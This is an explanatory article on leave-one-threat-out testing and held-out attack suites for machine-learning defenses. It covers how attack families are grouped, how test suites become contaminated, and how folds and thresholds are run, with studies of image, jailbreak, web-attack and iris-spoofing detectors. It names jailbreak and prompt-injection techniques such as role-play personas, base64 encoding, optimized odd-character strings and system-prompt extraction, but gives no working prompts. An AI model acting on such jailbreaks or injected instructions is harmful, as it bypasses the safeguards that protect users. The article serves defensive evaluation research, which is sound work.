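# Leave-one-threat-out testing and the reuse of held-out attack suites

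## What it means to hold out an attack

Leave-one-threat-out testing estimates how well a defended machine-learning system will cope with attacks that nobody prepared it for. The tester sorts known attacks into groups, trains the defense on all the groups but one, and measures how well it handles the group left out. The tester repeats this, leaving out each group in turn. Many researchers more simply reserve a fixed collection of attacks and test every new defense against it. Either estimate is good only while the withheld attacks have not influenced the defense. They can influence it without entering the training data, because researchers look at the scores, keep the designs that did well, and test again.

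### Attacks, defenses and scores

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example by labeling a photograph "stop sign". An attack alters the input so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, a case that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. More often, the attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Papers usually specify how large the change may be. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, while an L2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole image.

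A language model responds to text, so an attacker works on the prompt. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. NIST's examples include asking the model to play a Machiavellian character and writing the request in base64, an encoding that the model can read but that its safety training may not have covered. An attacker who isn't the user can use indirect prompt injection, which means putting hostile instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a job for someone else.

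Adversarial training is the best-known way to harden a classifier. During training, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST counts this among the few defenses that have held up, though the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the system still handles correctly. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues measured it for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019; figures from the 2023 revision). The model labels 76.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. A copy with adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 38.9% against the same attack and labels 54.5% of ordinary photographs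 correctly.

Attacks on language models are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to 4% of a set of harmful English requests when testers put them plainly, 61% when they used a jailbreak named Logic, and 15% when they used a second jailbreak. In Bengali, the second jailbreak was more successful than Logic, at 82% compared with 63%. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular model, attack, and setting, and is a poor guide to how well the next attack will work.

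The next attack is what a defender cares about. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness "a negative goal", because a defense truly works only if no attack gets past it. No list of tests can establish that. A test can still estimate performance on threats that the defender did not prepare for, and Kaufmann and colleagues write this quantity as

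$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S^{A}_{x}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

In this formula, *x* is an input, *y* its right label, *f* the classifier, and *S* the set of altered versions of *x* that attack *A* may produce. The indicator is 1 if the classifier still gets the altered version right. Taking the minimum lets the attacker choose any version in *S*, so a single misclassified version gives a score of 0. The expectation averages over inputs and over $\mathcal{A}$, the population of attacks that the system will meet in use. Nobody can sample from $\mathcal{A}$, so a held-out test substitutes a few known attacks (eight, with equal weight, in Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark), and the quality of the estimate depends on how well they represent $\mathcal{A}$.

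### Three degrees of "unseen"

Held-out attacks vary in how new they are to a defense, but papers use "unseen" and "unforeseen" for all of them. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, found that some researchers meant a stronger attack than the one used in training, while others meant any attack absent from training, even a weaker one. This section distinguishes three degrees of novelty.

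The mildest way to hold out an attack is to hold out only new instances of it. The defense trains on the attack's output, and the tester then runs the same attack on fresh inputs. *NeuroTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, begins with this kind of test. For each attack, the detector trains on 800 benign and 800 adversarial examples and is tested on another 200 of each. A good score means that the detector has learned the attack and not just memorized the examples, but it is no evidence of how the detector would do on any other attack.

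The next kind of holdout is a new algorithm within a known threat family. A threat family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism or a set of allowed changes to the input, and that the tester withholds or trains on together. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit on changes. Under the same limit, both search the same set of small pixel changes. *FeatureLens* (2025) trained detectors on one of four attack algorithms, including FGSM and PGD, and tested them on the other three, so its tests include this kind of holdout among others.

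Leave-one-threat-out testing is meant for attacks from a new family, which differ from the training attacks in their mechanism or in the set of changes they allow. For example, a classifier trained against small pixel changes might be tested on photographs overlaid with snowflakes whose brightness is tuned to cause an error. Similarly, the test for a filter trained on role-play jailbreaks might use strings of odd characters that an optimizer found.

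Dai and colleagues split the gap between training performance and performance under attack in a way that lines up with these degrees:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

*S* stands for the changes that the defender trained against and *T* for those that the attacker really uses. *L* is the expected loss when the attacker picks the worst allowed change, and *L̂* is the same loss on the finite training sample. The bracket on the right is the price of new instances; the one on the left is the price of a new family. A new algorithm gets no bracket, since *L* already assumes the worst change in the set, whoever finds it. (Real algorithms only approximate the worst, which is why PGD can break a model that withstands FGSM.)

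Researchers commonly train a single detector on a mixture of attacks, then report its score on each attack separately. This resembles a test on unseen threats but isn't one, because the detector was trained on every attack. *NeuroTrace* includes such an experiment and does not call the result "attack-agnostic" for that reason.

### A fixed suite or a rotation

A held-out suite is a fixed collection of attacks kept out of training and used only for testing. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which Kaufmann and colleagues later revised, contains an early statement of this rule. It introduced ImageNet-UA, a suite of six attacks on image classifiers, four of them new, including adversarial fog and adversarial snow. Kang, Sun and colleagues advised against adversarial training with any of the six, to keep the score valid, but encouraged training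 with other attacks. OpenAI, where two of them worked, described the method as testing against a "new held-out type of distortion".

*TERM* (2026) uses a fixed suite of seven jailbreak families for language models. It tests every defense on a given model with the same attack prompts, so that differences in score come from the defenses rather than from differences in the prompts.

Leave-one-threat-out withholds each family in turn instead. With families $F_1,\dots,F_K$ there are *K* rounds, or folds, and fold *i* yields

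$$\text{score}_i = M\big(f_{-i},\,F_i\big),$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the defense after training on every family except $F_i$, and *M* is the tester's measure, robust accuracy for instance. (*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) has the same formula with whole datasets of malicious prompts in place of families.)

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) provides a clean example. It covers four families of attack that try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions to it. In each fold, the paper keeps one family out of both training and validation, trains a detector on the other three and on harmless prompts, and tests it on the withheld family. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the withheld attacks in every fold and raised no false alarms. Because all four families have the same goal, the result applies to new ways of stealing a system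 prompt but not to attacks with other goals.

A fixed suite can test a finished defense that its makers might deploy, and teams working a year apart can compare their scores. A rotation tests a method for building defenses, because each fold trains a new copy. The deployed copy will presumably train on every family, so it will not be one of the copies tested. Rotation holds out each family once, which shows the tester which one does the most damage when the defense hasn't trained on it. It also lets the final defense train on every family, but the test requires *K* training runs.

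### Hidden from the training run, known to the researcher

In fold *i*, family *i* is withheld from the training run but not from the researcher. She knows what the attack does to an input, has probably read the paper that introduced it, and after one full rotation also knows the score on every family.

Suppose a researcher's detector does badly in the fold that withholds base64 prompts. She adds a step that decodes suspicious strings before the detector processes them, then reruns the rotation, and the score in that fold rises sharply. She followed the protocol throughout, and no base64 prompts entered training in that fold, but she has now built in a way to handle them by hand.

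In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines system-centric generalization as a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered. Developer-aware generalization requires that the developer has not encountered them either, which is equivalent to treating the developer as part of the system. A rotation can guarantee only a test of system-centric generalization, but a defender who wants to know about threats that nobody prepared for needs a test of the developer-aware kind. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) apply the developer-aware standard in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, where they ask for test problems that a system has never seen "in training or development".

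A fixed suite has this weakness too, once it is public. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer", but their advice covers only training, and every designer who read the paper knew all six attacks. The 2023 revision by Kaufmann and colleagues is stricter and rules out any use of the test attacks by the defense. It scores defenses on eight of its nineteen attacks and leaves the other eleven for tuning and for fuller evaluation. Attacks used for tuning are called development threats, which are families that a researcher uses to choose settings, but not to train the defense or report its final score. They give the designer an alternative to checking the test attacks while choosing settings, but they can't prevent her from doing so.

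A setting chosen outside the folds can affect the results a good deal. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests a detector that watches for a shift in the statistics of a prompt partway through. In each fold, the alarm threshold was tuned on the remaining attack families plus harmless prompts, and the detector was then tested on the withheld family. A second setting, the slack, controls sensitivity and stayed the same across folds. The table of leave-one-out results uses a high-sensitivity slack. The paper reports that at its standard slack, the detector's lead over its rival shrinks to a tie or a slight deficit, with 0.49 against 0.51 in one comparison, on a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The rival had the advantage of using its best setting in each fold. The paper discloses all this, and nothing suggests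 that the slack was chosen by looking at held-out results. But someone could choose it by comparing fold scores and still follow the leave-one-out procedure.

### Two kinds of contamination

People use the word "contamination" for two different ways in which a test goes stale.

Training contamination means that test attacks, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. Sculley and colleagues use "contamination" in this sense. Suppose a tester posts a suite of jailbreak prompts online with the refusals that a good chatbot should give. A developer trains next year's model on a web crawl that includes the page, and the model refuses those prompts because it has trained on the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names web scraping as the most common route. Contamination also happens when users paste test questions into a chatbot and the developer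 later trains on the conversations.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts paraphrases of test examples as contamination, as well as exact copies. It even counts new examples from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a random split. By that last standard, a test on new instances of a known attack is already contaminated, and withholding the whole attack family is one way to avoid this.

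Reuse contamination occurs when test scores influence the choice of defenses. The suite then no longer gives an independent estimate of how well the chosen defense works, even if none of the suite's attacks were used in training. Suppose a team builds thirty versions of a prompt filter, trains them all on clean data, runs each on the held-out suite and publishes the one with the best score. Each run is a query, meaning one evaluation of one version where someone who can act on the score sees it. The published filter may well be good, but its quirks also happened to suit these particular attacks, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

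This can happen without anyone misbehaving, and it can affect a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes how trying to improve on a popular benchmark favors techniques that suit that benchmark, and compares the effect to repeatedly using one validation set.

The standard remedy for training contamination is to search the training data for test items and delete any that turn up. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open language model of that name, treats this as an approximate substring search that checks whether each training document contains something close to a test item. Such a search can miss a paraphrase. It can't remove reuse contamination at all, because the thirty filters never trained on a test attack. The team used the suite to choose among thirty designs, and that choice affects the published filter's code and thresholds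 and the team's sense of what works. If the team scrubbed the training data again and retrained the winner from scratch, its score on that suite would still be the best of thirty.

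## Choosing what to withhold

A leave-one-threat-out score depends on how the tester groups attacks into threat families. Suppose two jailbreaks both present a harmful request as academic research, and a tester counts them as two families because they come from two papers. When the tester withholds one, the defense still trains on the other and will probably do well. If the tester instead counts them as one family and withholds both, the same defense may do much worse.

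*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses twelve jailbreak "families". Three of them are versions of one persuasive-paraphrase method and differ in the language model that wrote the paraphrases. In two others, an attacking language model refines a prompt over several attempts. A tester could reasonably count twelve families, or ten by counting the paraphrase versions as one, or nine by also counting the two refinement attacks as one. A tester who withheld each of the twelve in turn would train on two versions of the paraphrase method while testing on the third.

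Testers can draw the boundaries in at least four ways:

| Withhold by | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or tool | Attacks that a different procedure produced | Different tools can produce similar attacks |
| Mechanism | A different way past the safeguards | Families can share an encoding, a template or a secondary mechanism |
| Source dataset | Prompts that somebody else collected | The mechanism may stay in training, and unfamiliar formats can look like unfamiliar attacks |
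| Date | Attacks that appeared after a cutoff | Later attacks can reuse earlier ones |

### By algorithm or tool

The simplest way to choose what to withhold is by the name of the attack, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* does. Its attacks include PLeak, which uses stand-in models to search for queries that make a chatbot reveal its instructions, and LeakAgent, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning.

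These procedures have little in common, but a detector receives only the queries they produce. Part of this paper's detector looks for clusters of similar queries within a session, which any tool that keeps rephrasing one request will produce. The detector's near-perfect results on withheld families are therefore good evidence about other tools that rephrase, but weaker evidence about tools that don't. The paper notes that some attacks succeed with a single query and that repeated queries need not resemble each other.

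### By mechanism

Grouping by mechanism puts attacks together if they get past the safeguards in the same way, whoever wrote them. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, released a taxonomy of this kind for single-prompt jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that the taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves", the most specific mechanisms. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), who wrote the paper, use the taxonomy to choose the attacks in a benchmark whose prompts stay private.

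The taxonomy assigns each attack to exactly one leaf, based on its dominant mechanism if it combines several. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that putting a prompt in several categories inflates the benchmark's apparent coverage and makes successive releases hard to compare.

Filing each attack under its main mechanism suits a rotation because every attack then belongs to exactly one fold, but the same mechanism can still appear in several folds. For example, a prompt might encode a request and place it inside a role-play. If the tester files it under role-play, it stays in training during the fold that withholds encoding, and the defense learns about encoding from it. To prevent this, the tester can also record secondary mechanisms and remove from training every prompt that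 uses the withheld mechanism, although this makes the training set smaller.

The tester also has to choose a level of the tree. Withholding one of the four families should usually be a harder test than withholding one of the seventeen leaves, because it also removes a leaf's closest relatives from training. The tester could also use a different tree. *Guarding the Guardrails* sorts jailbreaks into seven mechanism-oriented families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. A claim about "unseen mechanisms" is hard to interpret without knowing which tree the tester used, and at what level.

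*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) shows how much results can vary with the attack family withheld. In the study, a fast model screens every web request and escalates suspicious ones to a slower reviewer. It may escalate up to 5% of harmless requests. The researchers withheld seven attack families from training in turn. One of the fast models was ModernBERT, a small language model that they trained to detect attacks. It escalated 99.8% of path-traversal attacks, which try to reach files that a site doesn't mean to serve, when its training included that family, and 55.4% of the same attacks when it didn't. But it escalated 98% of cross-site scripting attacks, which plant code in a page for visitors' browsers to run, even after training without that family.

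A simpler model, which looks only at short sequences of characters, also seemed to generalize. It escalated 88% of cross-site scripting attacks and 86% of command-execution attacks when each family was withheld. But the benchmark's software had encoded certain characters in a way that ordinary browsing rarely does, and several attack families shared this encoding. When the researchers decoded the characters and retrained the model, its figures dropped to 15% and 14%, because it had mostly learned the encoding. ModernBERT's results barely changed, so its success on these two families must be due to something other than the encoding.

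### By source dataset

Prompts in one dataset often share such quirks because the same team, tool or website produced them. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of Zenity, measures how much detectors of malicious prompts depend on these quirks. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include emails from the Enron corpus. Two datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 to withhold one at a time.

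The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. For the main experiment, Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message. He then trained a logistic regression to score how malicious each prompt is, using a learned weight for each activation.

The study reports AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

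$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{mal}})>s(x_{\text{ben}})\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(x_{\text{mal}})=s(x_{\text{ben}})\big).$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure whether a given threshold will work on new data.

In ordinary cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so prompts from the same dataset end up in both the training and test sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 under this procedure and 0.912 when Fomin withheld whole datasets. The share of malicious–harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The gap in AUC was 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B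 and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

Official test splits wouldn't have revealed the problem. Six of the datasets come with one, and the Llama probe's AUC on those was 0.997. On the same six datasets, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower when Fomin withheld the whole dataset. (The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so the individual gaps are approximate.)

One likely reason is that the probe can detect which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and its accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations and 96.6% on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Random guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for most datasets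 the source alone determines the label. But that isn't the whole explanation, because five datasets that mix the two classes still showed a gap of 12.5 points.

Fomin also looked for individual features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset. The measure is called coefficient retention:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* in a detector trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight in a detector trained without dataset *i*. The minimum corresponds to the dataset whose removal weakens the feature most. If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full detector and 0.1 without one dataset, its retention is at most 0.05. A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed, and a negative value means that removing some dataset makes the feature indicate the opposite class.

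At a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 highest-weighted Llama features (28%) and 22 of the top 50 Gemma features (44%) count as dataset shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging for Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. When Fomin removed the 14 Llama shortcuts, average AUC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources also didn't close the gap.

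Part of the drop comes from false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. The Enron emails contain no attacks, yet accuracy on them fell from 99.2% on their official test split to 82.6% when Fomin withheld them. False alarms matter to anyone deploying a detector, but they are a different problem from missing a new threat. The drop can also understate failure on new attacks, because withholding a dataset doesn't withhold its mechanism. Several of the datasets contain role-play jailbreaks, so the probe can still learn about role-play from the others when one is withheld.

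Fomin ran a second experiment that withheld whole categories of datasets at once. Pooled AUC fell by a further 2.8 points, but the effect on accuracy was very uneven:

| Category withheld | Accuracy, one dataset at a time | Accuracy, whole category at once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

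The two datasets of direct harmful requests are similar, and training on either one improved the probe's results on the other. Withholding one dataset at a time therefore overstated how well the probe generalizes to this category.

The small drop for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. That category has two datasets, but at least two of the mixed datasets outside it also contain jailbreaks. If those stayed in the training data, the experiment withheld only some of the jailbreaks. The three hidden-instruction datasets may have too little in common for training on some to improve accuracy on the others. Accuracy on one of them rose by 9.9 points when the other two were removed from the training data.

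### By date

In a date split, the tester trains the defense on attacks from before a cutoff and tests it on later ones. This is close to what a deployed defense faces, and the tester doesn't have to decide what counts as a family. The split works less well if old and new attacks come from the same source.

Kisielewicz and colleagues encountered this when they added exploits for software flaws from 2015–2024 to the training data and tested on 423 exploits for flaws from 2025 and 2026. Adding the older exploits raised the share of recent ones that the character-sequence model escalated from 34% to 94%, which looks like strong generalization from old attacks to new.

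But all the exploits came from templates for one scanning tool. To check whether the models were detecting attacks or just the scanner's style, the researchers made "benign twins" of 62 of the recent exploit requests by replacing the attack in each with an ordinary value, such as a search term. The character-sequence model escalated 52% of the twins. ModernBERT, with the same training, escalated 99% of the exploits and 89% of the twins. A third model received none of the values in a request, only things like its address and field names, and still escalated 93% of the exploits. Splitting the exploits by date had left the scanner's style in both the training and test sets.

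### Old parts in new attacks

Even with varied sources, a newly published attack can reuse parts of older ones. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, tested how far this is true of jailbreaks. They treat a jailbreak as a combination of skills. For example, two separately published attacks both disguise a request as academic work. From 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, they extracted 16,901 skills and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones, which they call primitives.

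The researchers set a cutoff of August 15, 2024. Attacks from before that date went into the dictionary, and they then tried to rebuild the skills in later attacks from its entries. In symbols, they looked for an approximation

$$s\approx\sum_{k}a_k d_k,$$

where *s* represents a later skill, the $d_k$ are the primitives, and all but a few of the weights $a_k$ are zero. On average, five to seven primitives were enough. As more attacks entered the dictionary, it explained later skills better at first, and then the improvement leveled off.

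If attackers mostly recombine a limited stock of skills, a defense can prepare for attacks that don't exist yet by training on many combinations. Dabas and colleagues trained two small open models this way and report fewer harmful responses to unseen attacks, without a jump in refusals of harmless requests. They also report that covering more skills in training helped.

The less encouraging reading is that the "unseen" attacks weren't very new. A defense that does well on them can handle familiar tactics in a new arrangement, but may fail against a tactic from outside the dictionary.

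I think each reading is right about different threats, and that the evidence for the first is stronger than a skeptic may think. But that evidence supports a narrower claim than "generalizes to unseen attacks."

 

A date split can't show which reading applies to a given defense, because skills seen in training also appear in the test attacks. A more direct test would withhold a skill by removing every attack that uses it from training. If the score holds up, the defense can cope with a skill it hasn't seen, but a collapse would mean its earlier success depended on familiar skills.

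The study also has two limitations as evidence about novelty. There are about five trillion ways to choose 6 of the 397 primitives, so an attack can consist entirely of known primitives and still be one that no defense has been trained on. Dabas and colleagues themselves find that training on single skills falls short against attacks that combine several. The leveling-off may also partly reflect what researchers happened to try in those two years.

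### Exposure in pretraining

All of these boundaries apply to data the tester controls. Many defenses start from a pretrained model, and the tester usually can't find out everything that was in its training data.

The web-attack study illustrates the difficulty. Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested two hosted models, Jev from TypeSafe and Clef from Cloudflare. Each takes a question about a web request, such as whether it is an attack, and returns a probability. Without further training, both escalated at least 97.6% of every withheld family, a far larger share than ModernBERT managed on path traversal.

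But withholding a family did not change these two models' decisions, because their weights were already fixed and the escalation threshold came from harmless traffic alone. The attack collections had long been public, and neither company fully documents its training data, so the high scores could reflect a general ability to recognize attacks or earlier exposure to these particular ones.

The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using exploits for flaws published after the models' release. Jev escalated all nine, and Clef escalated four of the five that came out after its own release. With only nine exploits, the 95% confidence interval for Jev's escalation rate extends down to 66%. All nine belonged to known classes of attack, and details of a flaw can circulate before its official publication date.

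They also tried withholding an attack by date, using a language model trained before Log4Shell, a widely exploited flaw in logging software, was disclosed in December 2021. Their plan required the model to first reach an AUC of at least 0.80 on two common attack families. It scored 0.19 and 0.23, meaning it usually rated attacks as less suspicious than harmless requests, so it was too weak to make a useful test.

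Certifying that an attack family is new to a pretrained model would require a complete record of the training data and a search that could recognize the attack in a paraphrase, a translation or a forum discussion of how it works. Outsiders rarely have the record, and nobody has a search that reliable. The same doubt applies to Fomin's probes. A withheld dataset was never used to train the probe, but the datasets are public, and Llama may have been trained on some of them. A tester can still truthfully say that the family was absent from all the training and tuning the tester did.

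### Checking a list of attacks

Suppose a tester wants to run a rotation for a prompt filter and has collected eight sets of attacks:

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | Role-play prompts from a public forum |
| B | The prompts in A, reworded by a language model |
| C | Requests presented as academic research, written by one language model |
| D | The same method as C, with a different language model |
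| E | Encoded requests |
| F | Encoded requests inside a role-play |
| G | One request, followed by 200 different strings of odd characters |
| H | Instructions hidden in emails that all use one template |

Before deciding on families, the tester can work through these checks:

1. **Compare the underlying requests.** Set G has 200 prompts but only one request, so a filter could catch them all by recognizing its topic. *Beyond AUROC* found the same flaw in one of its twelve sets and built a replacement with 850 different requests. It also tested those requests without the added strings, to see what the strings contributed. The tester should do both for G.

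2. **Search for near-duplicates.** Kisielewicz and colleagues reduce each attack to a skeleton: they decode it, put it in lower case, and replace each run of punctuation and spaces with a single space. Attacks with the same skeleton belong together. Skeletons won't match B's rewordings to the originals in A, so the tester also needs to compare meanings, for example with text embeddings, which place similar texts close together. A and B become one family. Harmless prompts need this check too: in Fomin's 18 datasets, 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

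3. **Trace each set to its method.** C and D differ only in which model did the writing, so they become one family.

4. **List every mechanism in each set.** F uses both role-play and encoding. The tester files it under role-play, the dominant mechanism, and also removes it from training in the fold that withholds encoding.

5. **Hide the attack and try to detect it anyway.** Kisielewicz and colleagues found that one web benchmark sent every attack in the same kind of request, and a classifier that never saw the attack text separated attacks from harmless traffic with an AUC of 1.000. After they moved the attacks into varied real requests, its AUC was 0.496, no better than guessing. For H, the tester should hide the instructions in many different emails, and add harmless emails that use the original template.

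6. **Try to predict the source.** If a classifier can easily name the set that a prompt came from, the filter can probably use the same clues. Harmless role-plays, encoded text and academic questions in the training and test data would make those clues less useful.

7. **Record when and where each set became public.** A came from a public forum, so a pretrained model may have seen it. The tester should list its exposure as unknown.

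The eight sets now fall into five families: role-play (A, B and F), academic pretexts (C and D), encoding (E), odd-character strings (the rebuilt G) and hidden instructions (the rebuilt H).

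## Running the folds and stating the uncertainty

Five families call for five folds, so a tester with the list above trains five copies of the prompt filter. The steps are the same for any number of families, *K*:

1. Split the harmless data into three parts: one for training, one for setting the alarm threshold and one for the final test. Everything from the same person, conversation or website goes in the same part.
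2. Choose a family to withhold. Remove its attacks, and any others that use its mechanism, from the data for training and for setting the threshold.
3. Train a new copy of the defense on the other *K* − 1 families and the first part of the harmless data. Start from the original weights, because the copy from the previous fold has already trained on the family now withheld.
4. Set the alarm threshold with the second part of the harmless data.
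5. Test the copy on the withheld family and the third part of the harmless data. Record the share of attacks it missed and the share of harmless inputs it flagged.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every family has had its turn.
7. Report both error rates for every fold, as well as the averages.

Any other settings also have to come from inside the fold. This is harder than it sounds, and the next section covers it.

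A common rule for step 4 is to accept a fixed rate of false alarms, such as 1%. Let $s_{-i}(x)$ be the suspicion score that the copy in fold *i* gives to input *x*, and let *V* be the second part of the harmless data. The threshold is then

$$t_i=\min\Big\{t:\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\mathbf{1}\{s_{-i}(x)>t\}\le 0.01\Big\}.$$

None of this uses the withheld attacks. The false-alarm rate on the third part of the harmless data may be well above 1%, which is useful to know because the same could happen in deployment.

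Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Modality Translation For Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used this rule in a seven-fold test. Their dataset contains attempts to fool face-recognition cameras with printed photos, replayed videos, glasses, fake heads and three kinds of mask. In the fold that withheld fake heads, the existing detector MC-PixBiS had an AUC of 0.913 on visible-light and infrared images, so it usually ranked fake heads as more suspicious than genuine faces. But at the threshold set beforehand, the average of its two error rates was 48.14%, close to the 50% that a detector would get if it never raised an alarm.

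AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it did not reflect this. Even a threshold chosen on the test images to flag exactly 1% of the genuine faces would have caught only 10.82% of the fake heads, and no operator could have chosen that threshold in advance.

A low score on a withheld family can mean that the family is hard for any detector, or that this detector needed to train on it. To find out which, the tester can train one more copy on all *K* families and test it on fresh attacks from each. If that copy also scores low on that family, withholding it did not cause the low score.

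### Seven folds of fake irises

In *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Boyd, Speth and colleagues (2022) ran a rotation on software that protects iris scanners. They combined 26 public datasets with 150,000 new images. Newer datasets often include older ones in full, so the researchers had to delete 341,416 duplicates, which left 458,790 images.

The collection covers seven types of attack: artificial eyes, patterned contact lenses, paper printouts of eyes, printouts of eyes wearing patterned lenses, diseased eyes, the eyes of dead people, and computer-generated irises. The printouts of eyes wearing lenses overlap with both the lens and the printout types. When the researchers withheld either lenses or printouts, they also removed the combination from training. When they withheld the combination, they also removed lenses and printouts, which left only four types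 for training.

The harmless test images were 5,331 images of live eyes from the LivDet-Iris 2020 competition, whose organizers had collected them independently. A detector therefore had to handle both a new attack and live eyes from a new source.

When the training data included all seven types, four of the five detectors classified more than 98% of images correctly. The best, a neural network called D-NetPAD, missed 0.18% of attacks and flagged 0.06% of live eyes as fake. In the fold that withheld printouts, it missed 75.10% of them. Another detector, RegionalPAD, missed only 10.45% of the printouts but flagged 98.31% of live eyes as fake.

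Boyd and colleagues conclude that the detectors failed to generalize in all seven folds. Some failures were milder than others. D-NetPAD caught more than half of the artificial eyes and more than half of the post-mortem ones. A combination of three detectors did better still on two types, missing 11.73% of post-mortem eyes and 20.34% of printouts. But it also flagged 10% to 16% of live eyes, and it still missed 82.83% of the printouts of eyes wearing lenses.

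These figures depend on the threshold as well as the network. The D-NetPAD results above use the fixed threshold its developers recommended. Boyd and colleagues also tried a threshold that flagged 0.2% of the live eyes in their validation data, and the same network then missed 97.51% of the printouts.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to report the folds, because the number of attacks varies so much between them. A detector that calls every eye live misses every attack, but its accuracy would be 95% in the fold for artificial eyes, which has 277 attacks and 5,331 live eyes. In the fold for contact lenses, which has 27,372 attacks and the same live eyes, its accuracy would be 16%.

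### Withholding more than one family

A tester can also withhold two or three families at once to see how well a defense works when its developers have prepared for fewer families. With eight families, there are 28 ways to withhold two and 56 ways to withhold three, so the number of training runs grows quickly.

Withholding attack types does not always raise the error rate. Li and colleagues tested their detector on depth and infrared images from a second dataset, with six attack types. Its average error rate was 0.96% when it trained on all six types, 0.98% when they withheld one type at a time, and 0.77% when they withheld three. But this is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because all six types are printed photos of faces with parts cut out. They differ in whether the eyes, nose or mouth are missing and in whether the attacker bends the paper, so training on one type largely prepares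 the detector for the others.

At the far end of this range, a model trains against a single attack and faces all the others. Kang and colleagues published a study of this kind with their ImageNet-UA benchmark in 2019. It covers 48 image classifiers, each trained against one of eight attacks at a particular strength, on 100 of ImageNet's categories. The score for attack *A* is

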